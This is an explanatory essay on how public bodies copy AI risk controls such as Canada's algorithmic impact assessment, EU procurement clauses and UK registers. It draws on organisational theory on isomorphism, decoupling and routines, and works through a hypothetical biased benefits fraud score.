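# How copied templates and routines shape AI risk controls in public bodies

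## What are these controls, and what would it mean to copy them?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, answer questions from the public and pick out benefit claims for checking. A mistake in such a system can leave a person without an income or a home, so many governments have introduced controls, which are required or recommended steps meant to find, reduce or disclose the risks of these systems. Three kinds recur across countries. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured questionnaire or discussion about a system's likely effects, which officials complete before or during its use. A procurement clause is standard contract text that sets a supplier's duties on risk, data, testing, explanation or audit. A register, or inventory, is a public list of the AI or algorithmic systems that a government uses.

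Governments borrow these documents from each other. Uruguay drew on Canada's impact assessment for its own Guide for Algorithmic Impact Study, according to *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a survey chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). When a government borrows another's questionnaire, does it gain protection for the people its systems affect, or only a document?

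### The controls at work on one system

A hypothetical national benefits agency buys a fraud-scoring system from a private company. The system scores each claim from 0 to 100, and the agency stops payment on any claim above 80 until an investigator has looked at it. The company trained the system on the agency's past investigations. Investigators used to concentrate on single parents, so the records overstate single parents' share of fraud. As a result, the system scores their claims too high, and nobody at the agency knows this yet.

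Under Canadian rules, the agency's staff would complete an impact assessment, and the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the benefits programme would answer for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online form with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. Departments complete it at the start of design and again before launch, then publish the final result, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The rules would apply to the fraud score even though an investigator makes the final decision, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that only support a decision. From Level II upwards, experts from outside the project must review the system before launch. In its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the government asks them to check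 the assessment answers first and continue only once the department has dealt with any discrepancy. A "major issue" in their report often means substantial changes before launch. The Assistant Deputy Minister receives the report with the department's response, and the department may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

The impact level is calculated from risk and mitigation scores. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, including up to 55 for questions about data, more than for any other area. The mitigation answers add up to at most 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of them deducts 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose the fraud score gets 88 risk points, or 52 percent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, "high impact". If the agency also earns 62 mitigation points, just above the 80 percent threshold, its risk score falls to 74.8,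 or 44 percent, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, a Level III system needs the approval of the department's most senior official, but a Level II system does not. The Secretariat also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. An agency that has never examined its training records could therefore get a lower risk score than one that examined them and found the skew.

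A procurement clause takes effect earlier, when the agency signs the contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are voluntary terms that a buyer can attach to its contract with a supplier. The buyer's officials fill in annexes on the system's purpose, data and required accuracy. Before delivery, the supplier must set up a risk management system, test the product against measures agreed in advance and hand over the technical documentation. The agency's contract managers read that documentation and may order an audit once per calendar year or after a substantial modification. If the audit finds a breach, the agency sets a deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The annexes are the weak point, because for accuracy the Commission supplies only a heading and an instruction to describe the required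 levels, and it leaves the supplier to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor could check the system against a maximum rate of false alarms for single parents, but not against a requirement of "high accuracy". The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses, by design, contain no substantive constraints of their own.

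The register entry usually comes last. In Britain, a lead official gathers facts from the staff who use the tool, the data scientists and the supplier, and writes the record. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) estimates that writing takes three to five hours once the official has the information, and tells departments to publish when a tool enters a pilot or full use. The record has a short summary for the general public and more detail for journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies. The government's examples of tools that belong in the register include a score that helps determine eligibility for benefits, but it advises caution about technical detail on fraud tools, since a cheat could use it to avoid being flagged. A missing or unfavourable entry has very few formal consequences. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of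 algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), central departments making certain spending requests must explain how they meet the publishing commitment, but answering "no" does not bring automatic rejection. That check concerns only missing records. If an agency published a full and damning record, the consequences would depend on whether a journalist, a claimant's lawyer or a member of parliament took it up.

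### From a template to a decision

All three controls depend on a template, a reusable document (questionnaire, contract text or list of fields) that tells a public body what to fill in or sign. Templates are easy to copy. Canada releases its questionnaire under an open licence, and anyone can download the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* as a spreadsheet. A routine is harder to copy because it is a repeated pattern of action involving several people, such as the way an office reviews a new system. In Canada, the routine around the questionnaire includes finding reviewers with about five years' relevant experience, allowing perhaps one to three months for their work, and giving their report to a senior official before launch. A government that copied only the 106 questions would get a score and a level, but the level would carry no duties.

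Whether a borrowed template works also depends on fit, the match between a control and the systems, law, staff and risks of the body that adopts it. The OECD advises governments to determine which safeguards fit their operations and contexts, and does not expect every government to adopt all of them. Some mismatches are trivial. Canada's form has a space for the name of the Assistant Deputy Minister, a rank that many countries lack, but an adopting government can change the title. Other mismatches can do real damage. The Canadian directive reserves the government's right to access and test a supplier's proprietary software for purposes such as an audit or investigation. Suppose the benefits agency is in a country whose contracts give no such right. Its staff could not answer many of the questions about the algorithm, and if the government had also copied the Canadian scoring instruction,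 each unknown would count as the lowest available risk. That instruction does limited harm where officials can get the facts, but here a supplier could lower its system's risk score by withholding them.

Four events are easy to confuse. A government adopts a control when it makes the step a rule or a recommendation. It uses the same wording when its template matches another government's text. Officials complete the document when they fill it in for a particular system. They act on it when an answer leads them to alter, delay, refuse or disclose something they otherwise would not have. Each of the first three can happen without the next. The benefits agency's government might order assessments in its own words, or reprint Canada's questions in a voluntary guide that no office uses. The agency might answer all 106 questions, record that single parents make up most of the flagged claims, and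 still launch the system as planned.

There is a measurable gap between adopting controls and completing them. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study of US federal agencies in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that key AI laws and orders required. Nearly half of the agencies had not published their required inventory. These counts don't show whether the requirements changed how agencies use AI, since an agency could publish its inventory on time without changing any system as a result. Organisation theorists use the term decoupling for a gap between formal policy and daily practice, or between a practice and its purpose, and institutional isomorphism for the process by which organisations in the same field come to resemble each other.

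A control is hollow if officials complete its documents but their answers could not have changed what the public body built, bought, disclosed or decided. An assessment that changed nothing is not necessarily hollow, because the system may have been sound. But if the agency had already signed the contract, announced the launch date and given nobody the authority to postpone the launch, the assessment was hollow whatever the staff wrote in it. Critics make a similar complaint about audits, which they call "audit washing" and the OECD describes as giving the appearance of due diligence.

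### Why likeness proves little

Two governments facing the same problem can write nearly the same document without either having looked at the other's. Anyone who gives some thought to a fraud score will want to know where the data came from, how often the system is wrong and how a claimant can appeal. Two offices that write those questions down will produce similar forms.

They may also obey the same law. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a full version aligned with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Act could therefore lead buyers in Portugal and Finland to sign near-identical text on data quality.

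Controls at two agencies may also look alike because they share a source. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires every agency that uses AI covered by the memorandum to publish a compliance plan, and OMB provides the template. Two agencies' plans will look alike because both followed OMB's instructions, so the similarity is not evidence that one agency imitated the other.

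Better evidence of copying comes from acknowledgements, dates, and details that make sense only in the country of origin. For example, if a government's form referred officials to an Assistant Deputy Minister and that government had no such post, the reference would be hard to explain except by copying.

Whether a control was copied is poor evidence of whether it protects people. Canada's Secretariat consulted public institutions, academics and civil society groups on its questionnaire, and a small government with two data specialists could not easily repeat that work. Such a government may do better with borrowed questions than with its own, provided that someone reads the answers and can delay a launch. However, officials who did not write a question may not know its purpose and may accept an answer that the people who wrote it would have rejected. A form that an agency wrote from scratch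 can be just as ineffective.

### Signs of a hollow control

Outsiders can rarely watch officials decide, so they have to judge from traces, such as identical text for different systems. Some sentences ought to be identical. ANU Cybernetics, on its page *Treasury*, tracks changes in the Australian Treasury's public statement about its use of AI and labels certain sentences "Template language", including the one reporting that the department has appointed an accountable official. If every department has appointed one, they may as well all use the same words. The same repetition would be alarming in an account of risks. A fraud score and a chatbot fail in different ways, so an agency that described their dangers in one shared paragraph probably did not examine either. Reasons for exempting a system deserve the same suspicion. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found in *Palimpsestic Accountability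 in the US Federal AI Inventories* that where US agencies moved AI uses out of the category that brings closer scrutiny, most gave no reason or a template sentence.

Some blank fields matter more than others. An entry can give the system's name, purpose and contact address in full and still omit the facts a reader would need to object. For the fraud score, those facts are its error rate among single parents and how to appeal. A gap is less troubling when it is explained. British departments may redact a field, and the government asks them to say briefly why.

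A record in which no system was ever changed or refused is harder to interpret. It means almost nothing for one system, but across a hundred it begins to suggest that the answers do not affect decisions, though some teams may have dropped a bad idea as soon as they saw the questions. Public registers are unlikely to show these dropped ideas, because the British rules do not expect departments to publish records for tools that never reach a pilot. Drafts of the assessment, reviewers' comments and contract amendments would be better evidence.

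The remaining sign is that no reader has the power to object, which an outsider can often check in the rules before any form exists. American agencies do have such a reader on paper. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for detecting fraud against government services, and an agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system. A colleague who took no part in the development reviews the assessment, and an official who has seen the comments signs to accept the risk. If the system does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it, unless its Chief AI Officer has granted a waiver or the system is a limited pilot. OMB also encourages agencies to let officials who are accountable for the system's results accept the risk. In the benefits agency that could well be the head of fraud prevention, who would have full authority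 to stop the launch but a strong interest in going ahead.

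## Why do organisations in one field come to look alike?

Public bodies copied each other's procedures long before they had AI systems to control, and sociologists have studied the reasons for almost fifty years. Much of their evidence comes from civil service reform in American cities. In the early 1900s most cities used patronage, in which politicians gave municipal jobs to supporters who then helped them win the next election. Civil service rules made applicants sit competitive examinations and stopped politicians from dismissing employees for political reasons. Congress introduced such rules for part of the federal workforce in the Pendleton Act of 1883, and hundreds of cities adopted their own over the next eighty years. Some did so because patronage worked badly for their large workforces, others because their state required it, and some may have done so simply because other modern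 cities had.

### Formal structure as a source of legitimacy

Until the 1970s, most organisation theorists thought organisations had rules and departments because these made them more efficient. They argued that complicated work needs coordination, so organisations that coordinate well should outcompete those that don't. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, challenged this explanation by pointing out that researchers kept finding organisations that did not follow their own formal structures. Staff broke rules and left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to control the work. If formal structure often fails to coordinate work, its spread needs some other explanation.

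Meyer and Rowan attributed the likeness to legitimacy, the belief among funders, courts, staff and the public that an organisation is run properly. They used "formal structure" to mean an organisation's official plan of offices, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that connect them. The plan draws on what they called myths, which are not necessarily false. A myth turns a social purpose into a technical matter with a correct procedure, which people take for granted without checking its results. One of their examples is hiring, where personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organisations once psychologists had a theory of how to select staff and a way to certify specialists in it. Applicants and government agencies tended to trust employers that followed the accepted procedures, and an employer without them looked negligent.

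A procedure can protect an organisation even if nobody relies on it. Meyer and Rowan observed that companies employ economists whose analyses help to win over investors and customers "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". After a failure, managers can point to the same analyses as evidence that they decided prudently. A public agency could use a completed risk assessment for both purposes.

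Adopting the accepted structure brings resources and a better chance of survival whether or not the work improves. The effect should be strongest where outsiders cannot judge the work. A customer can inspect a car, and a government can take its maker to court. It is much harder to use a school's graduates to show that it is failing, so schools keep their funding almost automatically as long as they follow the rules on teachers' credentials and topics of study. Meyer and Rowan considered government bureaucracies similar to schools in this respect, because their methods vary and their results are hard to judge. They also expected powerful organisations to build their own procedures into the rules for everyone else, as carmakers do when they try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car. A government whose form becomes the international model gains in a similar way, since it already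 complies. The 1977 article supports these claims with illustrations and reasoning, not a statistical test.

### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000) that when managers try, for good reasons, to change their organisations, they paradoxically make them more alike. They described this as happening within a field, which consists of the organisations that provide similar services and their suppliers, customers and regulators. They called the process institutional isomorphism and attributed it to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

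Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organisation depends for money or legal authority. It should be strongest when one body controls most of the supply, because the organisation then has few alternatives. American cities came under this pressure in 1939, when Congress amended the Social Security Act. The amendment required merit-based personnel systems for state and local employees who administered funds for social security, health or unemployment compensation, even where a mayor disliked such systems.

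Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When officials do not know which methods produce which results, or cannot agree on what they want to achieve, they can avoid a long search by copying an organisation that seems successful. Organisations should become alike faster when they can see fewer models to copy. DiMaggio and Powell gave the example of late nineteenth-century Japan, whose government sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France, and the navy and postal system in Britain. The choice of different countries suggests that imitation can involve a good deal of thought.

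Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who took the same degrees and belong to the same associations carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. The effect should be greatest where employers insist on credentials and the associations are active. City managers had such an association, and in the early 1940s its yearbooks listed the year each city had adopted civil service, so a manager whose city had not adopted it could see how many others had. Norms are not always adopted, however. The National Municipal League, a reform organisation, included civil service in its model programme for city government, but reformers regularly failed to get it enacted because it would have taken control over jobs away from elected politicians.

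This literature usually treats governments as the source of pressure on companies and charities. In *Institutional Isomorphism and Public Sector Organizations*, Frumkin and Galaskiewicz (2004) asked whether governments are also subject to it. They used the National Organizations Survey of American workplaces to compare public bodies with businesses and nonprofits. Public bodies were more susceptible to all three pressures, while the effects on the other two sectors were less consistent. Meyer and Rowan's argument would suggest this result, since a public body rarely has sales figures to show that an unfashionable structure works. But a survey of this kind can only show that organisations under more pressure tend to have different structures. To see whether pressure or practical need came first, researchers have to follow the same organisations over time.

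### Civil service reform as a test

In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker traced the adoption of civil service procedures in 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935. They separated cities whose state required the reform from cities that could choose. In the early twentieth century, only New York, Massachusetts and Ohio required it. In those states, the reform spread quickly and directly from the state to the cities. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and they asked which cities adopted it first.

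Before 1915, cities with the greatest need for civil service adopted it at a higher rate than others, as we would expect if need drove adoption. Larger cities adopted it earlier, as did cities with a larger middle class, which Tolbert and Zucker inferred from smaller shares of manufacturing workers and of residents who could not read. Later, these characteristics stopped predicting which of the remaining cities would adopt it. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early adopters were solving their own problems, while the later ones were conforming to what had become the accepted way to run a city.

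Some invented figures show how the inference works. Suppose that 30 of 100 large cities and 5 of 100 small ones adopt civil service before 1915, so size is a good predictor of early adoption. In the next twenty years, 40 of the remaining 70 large cities and 54 of the remaining 95 small ones adopt it. The rate is now 57 percent in both groups, so the needs that come with a larger city and workforce cannot explain why some of these cities adopt and others don't.

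It is less certain that later adopters were imitating other cities. When measured characteristics stop predicting adoption, cities may have begun to copy each other, or an unmeasured characteristic may have become more important. Pressure from firefighters is a plausible candidate, because civil service protected them from losing their jobs after an election. In 1932 firefighters in Salem, Oregon, dropped leaflets across the city in support of a civil service ordinance. The *Municipal Yearbooks* of the period list branches of the firefighters' union in 51 percent of the cities that had civil service by 1940, but in only 19 percent of those that did not. Civil service may itself have caused some of that gap, since secure jobs make it easier to organise a union. Even so, a late adopter may have been responding to its own employees rather than copying other cities.

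Anirudh Ruhil's *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* (2003) also gives local conditions a larger role. It models how long 252 cities went without a merit system between 1900 and 1940. When and where reform occurred depended largely on state factors, such as whether the state had its own merit system, and on city factors such as population, region, the length of politicians' terms and the use of citywide elections. This does not flatly contradict Tolbert and Zucker, because Ruhil included political institutions, and a factor that mattered over the forty years as a whole could still have lost much of its influence by the end.

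Civil service did not become universal either. Among 1,371 American cities with usable records, 38 percent had it in 1940, and only 21 percent did in the South. Tolbert and Zucker studied larger cities, so a norm may well have spread among those without reaching small towns. Their firmer result is the contrast between states that required the reform and states that left it to the cities, because they could observe the state pressure but had to infer imitation from the fact that city characteristics stopped predicting adoption.

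### Decoupling

Tolbert and Zucker recorded when a city adopted civil service rules, not whether it then hired on merit. Meyer and Rowan expected a gap between adopting rules and following them. Conforming to general rules often conflicts with getting the work done, but an organisation that drops the rules loses its standing. It can escape the conflict by keeping the rules on paper while staff work much as before. Managers then coordinate and inspect less, and rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

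City politicians could adopt civil service reform and still practise patronage. Many early civil service systems covered only certain departments, most often police and fire. Politicians could also manipulate the examinations to get their supporters hired, although they found it harder to get round the ban on dismissal without cause. The same ordinance could therefore change how a city dismissed staff without changing how it hired them. Politicians could also use the language of reform to disguise patronage. In 1926 the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania, threatened to dismiss firefighters to make room for new hires, and their union accused the mayor of settling political scores under the guise of raising civil service standards.

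Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call such a gap policy–practice decoupling. They argue that researchers' attention to it has obscured means–ends decoupling, a more common and more consequential problem. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation does what its policy requires, but the activity has little connection with the policy's goal. For example, a city might follow its rules by running its firefighters' examination honestly and appointing the top scorers. An inspector checking the city's conduct against those rules would find nothing wrong, but if the examination tests spelling and arithmetic, the city may still end up with firefighters who cannot get a hose up a ladder.

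Means–ends decoupling survives full compliance because the usual remedies only enforce compliance. Audits, deadlines and penalties can force a city to hold the examination it promised, but they do not improve the questions. They can even make a poor examination harder to replace, because auditors prefer a uniform standard they can check, and a fire chief who tried a better test might fail the audit. Somebody would have to compare examination scores with performance at fires to find the fault. In many fields such a comparison is difficult because outsiders cannot see what staff do, cannot trace the result back to the policy, or cannot measure the result at all.

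Demands for accountability and transparency have made it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies, so Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to matter more. Where the link between means and ends is unclear, monitoring and evaluation make internal structures more complicated, keep organisations constantly reforming and often divert resources from their core goals. The imagined fire department would end up with an examinations office, a redesigned test every few years and less money for training. Bromley and Powell base their argument on a review and critique of earlier research, so it is a good reason to look for the problem in heavily audited organisations but not a measure of how often it occurs.

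### The account from policy diffusion

Researchers on policy diffusion study whether one government's choices alter those of others. They wanted to explain why, in the 1980s and 1990s, the variation between countries in openness to foreign capital and in privatisation revenues fell by more than half. Part of that convergence might have come from governments reaching the same policies independently, and the rest from their influence on one another.

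Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, set out four theories of how the influence works:

- **Coercion:** powerful states and international financial institutions threaten sanctions, or promise aid in return for policies such as free trade.
- **Emulation:** expert communities and international organisations define what counts as progress, and governments follow. The review calls this the constructivist theory.
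- **Competition:** governments lower the cost of doing business in order to attract investment and sell exports, and their rivals have to respond.
- **Learning:** governments revise their policies in the light of their own experience and of results elsewhere.

Coercion and emulation have close counterparts in DiMaggio and Powell's scheme. Competition and learning make this a rival account, because they explain why governments adopt a policy by the consequences they expect from it. If a reform fails in the first three countries to try it, governments that are learning should lose interest, while those that are emulating may adopt it anyway, as long as experts and international organisations still recommend it.

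In the conclusion to a book of studies on the spread of markets and democracy, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation as explanations, but judged that learning as economics textbooks describe it demands too much information and inference. A government that wanted to learn from a neighbour's privatisation would need to know what the neighbour had actually done, what happened afterwards and what would have happened anyway. Competition is a more convincing explanation where investors can see directly how a policy affects their returns, as they can with taxes. It explains internal procedures less well, since few investors choose a country for the way its ministries assess their own proposals.

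Regulatory impact assessment is one such procedure. Officials use it to estimate the likely effects of a proposed law or regulation before the government adopts it. Claudio Radaelli examined its spread across Europe in *Diffusion without convergence* (2005). Governments adopted the name and much of the same vocabulary, but they did not converge on one practice. Under the same name, one country might fully compare costs and benefits while another briefly checked the burdens on business. Radaelli attributed the differences to political context, including who wanted the assessments, what they hoped to gain and how each country made its rules. A researcher who only counted adoptions would have concluded that European governments were becoming more alike. Some of the differences may have been sensible adaptation and others may have been decoupling. Researchers would need to look closely at how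 officials in each country used the assessments to tell which.

### Objections and replies

Critics of institutional theory complain that its three pressures are hard to tell apart in data. Suppose a city adopted civil service in 1940, when the federal requirement under the Social Security Act had just changed, several neighbouring cities already had the reform, and the city manager's professional association was tracking who had adopted it. Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure could each explain why the city adopted it then. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that the types overlap in practice and offered them as an analytical distinction. Researchers can still look for cases where only some of the pressures apply, as Tolbert and Zucker did when they separated cities under a state requirement from the rest. They can also compare departments within one city. If the city had also brought its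 parks department under civil service in 1940, the federal requirement could not have been the direct reason, because it did not cover parks.

Another objection is that legitimacy can be a rational aim. If adopting a procedure brings money and deflects criticism, a city that adopts it is pursuing its interests, and an economist can explain the decision without referring to myths. Both sides accept much of this. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations gain resources by adopting accepted structures, and DiMaggio and Powell's paradox concerns rational people. All four disagree with the efficiency explanation about where the reward comes from. A city whose funders reward it for having an examination has little reason to find out whether the examination selects good firefighters, however shrewdly its officials calculate. This reply is weaker as a defence of the further claim that people adopt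 some procedures without calculating at all, because they cannot imagine a respectable organisation without them. Adoption dates cannot show whether this happened, though minutes and letters from the time might.

The theory may also be too flexible, because opposite findings can seem to confirm it. If practices in two cities grow alike, a researcher can call it isomorphism, and if only the paperwork does, decoupling. The best way to avoid this is to predict where each should occur. Meyer and Rowan's comparison of cars and schools does this to some extent. It implies that rules and work will match closely where outsiders can inspect the product, and loosely where they cannot. A car factory that prospered for years with formal procedures unrelated to the work on its assembly line would be evidence against their account.

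### What each explanation predicts

These theories predict different things about how a procedure spreads and what happens to it afterwards. The table below groups the explanations into imitation, pressure and fit. Imitation covers mimetic pressure and emulation. Pressure covers laws, funding conditions and competition. Fit covers learning from results and solving a local problem independently. Professional norms count as pressure if an association can withhold a credential or accreditation, and as imitation if its members only pass on a model they admire.

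A single row is not enough to establish which explanation fits a case. A city might copy an ordinance word for word because its lawyers had checked that it suited local conditions, or adopt one under orders and later find it useful. The explanations are easier to tell apart when several rows support the same one.

| | Imitation | Pressure | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Adoption follows a prominent example or a growing number of adopters, and local need predicts little | Adoption clusters around a law, deadline or funding condition, among bodies subject to it | Bodies with the greatest need adopt first, and those without the problem may never adopt |
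| **Wording** | Close to the admired model, sometimes including details that make no sense locally | Close to the text of the rule or the authority's own template | Similar where the problem is the same, different where law or work differs |
| **Local adaptation** | Mostly names and titles | Enough to satisfy the authority | Substantial, with irrelevant parts removed and missing ones added |
| **Use** | Uneven, and often stronger in public statements than in daily work | Concentrated on whatever the authority checks, and likely to fade if checking stops | Staff use it in decisions even when nobody outside is checking |

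## Why does the same form produce different work in different offices?

Theories of isomorphism and diffusion mostly explain why a public body adopts a procedure. Research on organisational routines examines what happens when people carry it out. Much of the evidence comes from ethnography, in which a researcher spends months or years inside an organisation watching people repeat the same tasks. *Beyond Routines as Things* (2016), by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, introduced a journal's special issue on the subject and describes routines as practices whose internal dynamics contribute to both stability and change.

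### Ideas, actions and documents

Two offices can use the same form and do different work because the actions in a routine can vary a good deal before people stop recognising the pattern. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, challenged the idea that routines only produce inertia. Their definition of a routine, which D'Adderio (2014) quotes in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, requires the pattern of actions to be "recognizable". Scholars used to liken routines to computer programs, as Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) recount, which would imply that two offices with the same form do the same work.

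Feldman and Pentland separate two aspects of a routine, using terms they adapted from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect is people's idea of the routine, such as "we assess every new system before launch". The performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular occasion. People use the idea to guide their actions and to justify them afterwards, and their actions maintain or change the idea. Forms, written procedures and software are artifacts. They can influence both aspects, but a form is neither the idea of an assessment nor the work of doing one.

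The hypothetical benefits agency with the fraud score illustrates all three. The government sends the agency a form that includes the question "Could the data be biased against any group?" The form is the artifact. Before anyone opens it, the staff have ideas of what an assessment is. The project manager thinks of it as the last permission needed before launch, the lawyer as a record to show a court, and the data scientist as a test of accuracy. These ideas are the ostensive aspect, and D'Adderio stresses that people do not all share a single version of it. Supervisors of university accommodation, for example, held very different views of the same routine.

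Three weeks before the launch, an analyst starts on the form by opening one a colleague completed for a chatbot and copying the answers that seem to apply. The analyst emails the supplier about bias, and the supplier replies that it follows industry standards on fairness. The analyst writes "low risk, confirmed by supplier", the lawyer checks the paragraph on legal authority, and the project manager signs. Nobody has lied or left a question blank. These actions are the performance of the routine.

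A second agency has the same form and system. Its analyst asks a fraud investigator how the team chose its cases in the past, and the investigator remembers concentrating on single parents. The analyst then asks for separate results for single parents and finds that the system flags far too many of them, and the project manager postpones the launch. Both analysts read the same question, so its wording cannot explain the difference. The next analyst in the first agency has two old forms to copy from. When the second agency buys its next system, the staff expect the analyst to talk to the investigators, although nobody has added this to the form.

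The ostensive aspect of a routine is hard to observe, and researchers still disagree about what it is. Feldman later argued that it should be understood through people's actions, and turned to a new concept, "patterning". Watching several assessments is a more reliable way to learn how an agency assesses its systems than asking a manager, who may describe only how assessments are officially meant to work.

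### Designing a form and hoping for the work

*Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) uses a failed software implementation to describe a common mistake. Managers design an artifact and expect a pattern of action to follow from it. Pentland and Feldman call this a folly because a routine is a generative system. The people who take part respond to one another, and together they can produce very different work from the same document.

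A government that finds its agencies' assessments shallow would have to decide who talks to the investigators, whether they do so before the agency signs the contract, and who can postpone the launch. It might also send someone to lead the discussion, as facilitators do in some Dutch assessments. If it only replaced the form's question on bias with five more detailed ones, the first agency's analyst would send the supplier five questions instead of one.

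The document still matters. Without a question on data, the second analyst might never have gone down the corridor. A form also has more influence when something depends on it, for example when the finance office will not pay a supplier until it has the assessment's reference number. This rule would ensure that an assessment exists, though the finance office would have no reason to read it.

### The routine as a truce

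Staff may understand a new form and still have reasons to keep it from changing their work. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described routines as truces. As D'Adderio explains the metaphor, people in an organisation have divergent interests, but authority and hierarchy let them coordinate for a time. In the benefits agency, the fraud unit wants to stop more payments, the lawyers want to lose fewer appeals, and the IT department wants to deliver on time. The usual approval process maintains the truce by giving each of them control over part of the work. The fraud unit picks the score above which payments stop, the lawyers edit the letters to claimants, and the IT department sets the launch date.

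A serious impact assessment threatens the existing division of labour between an agency's units. If the lawyers ask why payments stop at a score of 80 rather than 90, they are questioning a decision that belongs to the fraud unit. The easiest way to avoid a quarrel is to divide the form the way the work is already divided. Each unit answers the questions about its own area, often with text it has already written for another document, and nobody comments on anyone else's answers. The agency thus absorbs the form into its existing work, possibly without any bad faith, since an office that renegotiated every division of labour for each new system would get little done.

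D'Adderio finds that earlier accounts of this kind focused on the stability a truce brings and neglected how people reach it. Later research suggests that truces and conflict coexist. In a study by Zbaracki and Bergen, a company's sales and marketing groups viewed price adjustments differently and sometimes came into open conflict over them. The company relied on its hierarchy to keep the process working. An assessment that raises an unwelcome fact will probably cause conflict too, and the result will depend on who settles it. If the head of fraud prevention makes the final decision, the lawyers will soon stop asking about the threshold.

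### The case for copying closely

Even if offices bend every form to their own habits, research on how companies spread their best practices gives a reason not to adapt a borrowed control to local conditions from the start. A company with an excellent branch often cannot tell which of the branch's habits make it excellent, a problem researchers call causal ambiguity. If a second branch copies the first but changes five things and gets poor results, nobody can tell which change caused them, and the first branch is no longer much use for comparison.

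Copying exactly also has drawbacks, because it delays improvements and can provoke resistance from local staff. D'Adderio traces the term for this tension, the "replication dilemma", to a 2001 article by Winter and Gabriel Szulanski. In *Getting It Right the Second Time*, Szulanski and Winter (2002) advise managers to copy an existing practice exactly and modify it only once the copy is running.

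In this research, "template" means a working example, not a blank form. It could be a branch where staff already carry out the practice and others can visit, ask questions and compare their own work. *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer* (2020), from the business school INSEAD, where Szulanski teaches, describes how Xerox tried to repeat its American success in its European units without such an example. The company drew up a blueprint for managing sales with computers, combining practices that nobody had ever tested or used together. It failed so badly that Xerox was ready to abandon the project. Szulanski showed that the company could do better by first getting the practices to work in pilot units, which the other units could then use as benchmarks.

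That episode was part of a longer investigation. *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) follows three successive transfers at Rank Xerox, Xerox's European subsidiary, over eight years and in 15 countries. It treats them as a natural experiment in which the treatment was the use of a working example, and measures how fully each unit adopted the practice and how well the practice performed there. An earlier analysis of the Rank Xerox transfers (Szulanski and Jensen, 2004) supported the hypothesis that a working example makes a practice easier to transfer. The working example also helped to persuade people, which the original theory had not included. Presumably a sales manager who doubts a manual is more likely to believe a colleague whose office already works that way.

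The transfers took place within one company and the same set of countries, so lasting national differences are unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers did not choose which transfers had a working example, and the company may also have become better at transferring practices over the eight years.

The evidence on adaptation comes from a wider set of companies. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski analysed 122 transfers of best practice within companies. They expected adaptation to make transfers across borders easier, but found that it made them significantly harder. Part of this association could arise because staff adapt a practice when the transfer is already going badly. In a 2006 dissertation, *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines*, Jensen also studied when businesses adapt a standard model, and found that moderate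 adaptation was associated with better performance but any adaptation early or late in a unit's life was harmful.

Exact copying is not always necessary. In *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005) followed two organisations with many units and found that, in certain circumstances, units working from principles did as well, as quickly and as cheaply as units with a working example. This is a significant exception to the advice to copy exactly, which Winter also co-wrote. Anna Jonsson, an IKEA expert at Lund University, and a co-author argue in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009) that IKEA expanded without following the rigid sequence of settling on a formula, freezing it and copying it.

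D'Adderio spent three years observing an electronics company as it transferred the production of a computer server from one location to another. The company was under pressure to copy the process exactly and to improve it at the same time. Its staff did both by maintaining one set of practices for staying aligned with the original and another for improving on it, and they shifted the balance between the two over time.

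This research gives governments a reason to study how an office uses a form before they redesign it. A government that downloads Canada's questionnaire doesn't get an example of it in use. For that, its officials would need to visit a department that uses it to assess real systems and lets them read the drafts, hear the reviewers' objections and see a launch date change. They could then follow the same steps on one of their own systems before cutting any questions.

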